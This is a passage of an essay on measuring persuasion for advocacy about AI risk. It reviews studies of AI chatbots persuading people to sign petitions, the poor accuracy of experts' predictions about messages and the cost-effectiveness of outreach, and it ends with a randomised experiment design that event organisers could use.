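Advocates who want new laws need people to act, and a change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this on 14,779 British adults in September 2025 and March 2026. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. To count as signing, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

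The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also changed opinions of the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, the correlations between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing were 0.05 and 0.18, neither of them significant. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion. In the second experiment it was the worst of the eight ways to get a signature, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best, which let the AI combine all the techniques, raised it by 23.7.

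The data can't rule out a true correlation of about 0.5, because there were only 15 versions and signing differed little between them. The researchers also found that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, which might explain why no correlation appeared. A talk to a sympathetic audience could therefore be worthwhile if it brings many people to act, even if it changes few opinions, and a talk to doubters could be worthwhile if it changes many opinions, even if few people act.

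Signing a petition takes a minute, and the researchers note that more demanding behaviour might respond differently. Donations provide some evidence on this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of human persuaders, people could also donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. When the researchers gave them another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

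None of these experiments was about AI risk, but they are a reason to count signatures as well as opinions when comparing messages about jobs with messages about extinction.

### How well professionals predict

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether experienced campaigners can tell which messages will work, in which case advocates could ask them instead of running surveys. They took 172 messages on 21 political issues, such as cancelling student debt and increasing border security, from voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. They measured each message's effect in an experiment with 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

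Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but after the researchers corrected for that, the professionals' predictions weren't meaningfully better than the public's. Experience and expertise on the issue didn't help. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the professionals said they were directly involved in developing messages. Kalla recommends that campaigns run similar experiments instead of trusting their instincts.

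Other evidence is more favourable to experts. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, professionals and laypeople predicted how seven messages would change Americans' attitudes to wearing masks. The academics and professionals were more accurate than the laypeople, and the predictions correlated with the results, but every group expected larger effects than the messages had. In the AI Impacts polls, the arguments that the two organisers thought weakest did roughly worst, though they hadn't expected the argument from expert opinion to come last.

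An expert's confidence is therefore weak evidence about which message will work. This applies to MIRI's confidence in blunt messages and the Seismic Foundation's confidence in messages about jobs and children. Expecting large effects also leads to poorly planned tests, since an organiser who expects a ten-point change will plan a test too small to detect a three-point one.

### Persuading people and reaching them

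Ben Tappin, one of Kahan's critics, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than how persuasive it is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. For example, a talk that persuades 10 people in a hall of 100 persuades fewer people than a video that persuades one in a thousand of its 100,000 viewers. An advocate might still prefer the talk if the 100 people were legislators.

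Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading somebody when a campaign has to find its own audience. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's experimental effect would remain when it ran as an online advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, which reduced a five-point effect to 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand viewings, that is $100 for each person persuaded. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, depending on how they recruited people, assuming that it kept its whole effect.

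The comparison depends almost entirely on those assumptions. With the experts' median of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, making it much cheaper than the chatbot. Getting people to talk was also hard. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of $1 for a conversation, 73 wrote at least two messages.

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch multiplied the minutes people watched by scores for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much they valued that message. Good channels delivered 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar. One creator replied that his figure should be 389 instead of 18, because Chen and Abramovitch had overstated his costs and underestimated his viewing time. The scores are personal judgements, and two people could reasonably disagree by a factor of ten. Minutes watched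 also don't show whether anybody changed their mind, so they can complement a controlled test but not replace one.

### A test an organiser could run

An organiser with more sign-ups than seats can run a proper experiment for little more than the cost of sending emails. Suppose 400 people sign up for a talk in a hall that holds 200.

1. Choose one main question and publish it before the event, along with how you will analyse the answers. It could be the Harvard survey's question about extinction, with the same ranges to choose from each time. Add a factual question with a known answer, such as what the median expert said in the 2023 survey, to check whether the event makes people better informed.
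2. Ask everyone both questions when they register, and give each person an anonymous code to match their answers.
3. Draw lots for the seats, and promise the other 200 people a recording later.
4. The morning after, send the questions to all 400, from the organiser and not the speaker. Compare the groups as the draw made them, including people who won a seat but stayed at home. Otherwise the least interested people drop out of one group only.
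5. In the same email, offer something to do, such as signing a petition, and count how many people in each group do it. For a debate, offer a choice between causes that the two sides support.
6. Ask the questions again after five weeks, then send out the recording.

With 200 people in each group and matched answers, this test can detect a difference of about 8 points on a question that splits the audience evenly. If only three quarters of the people with seats turn up, the talk has to move attendees by about 11 points for the test to detect it. Most talks probably have a smaller effect, so "no detectable difference" will be a common result, and the organiser should publish it with the number of people who answered each time.

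At a debate where everybody who applies gets a seat, the organiser can shuffle two kinds of card and hand them out at the door, so that a random half of the audience answers the question before the speakers begin and the other half answers it at the end. Nobody answers twice, so an earlier answer can't influence a later one. But an audience of 200 would reveal only a difference of about 20 points or more. Ten debates using the same question and cards would lower that to about 6 points, although the result would then describe debates in general and not any one pair of speakers.
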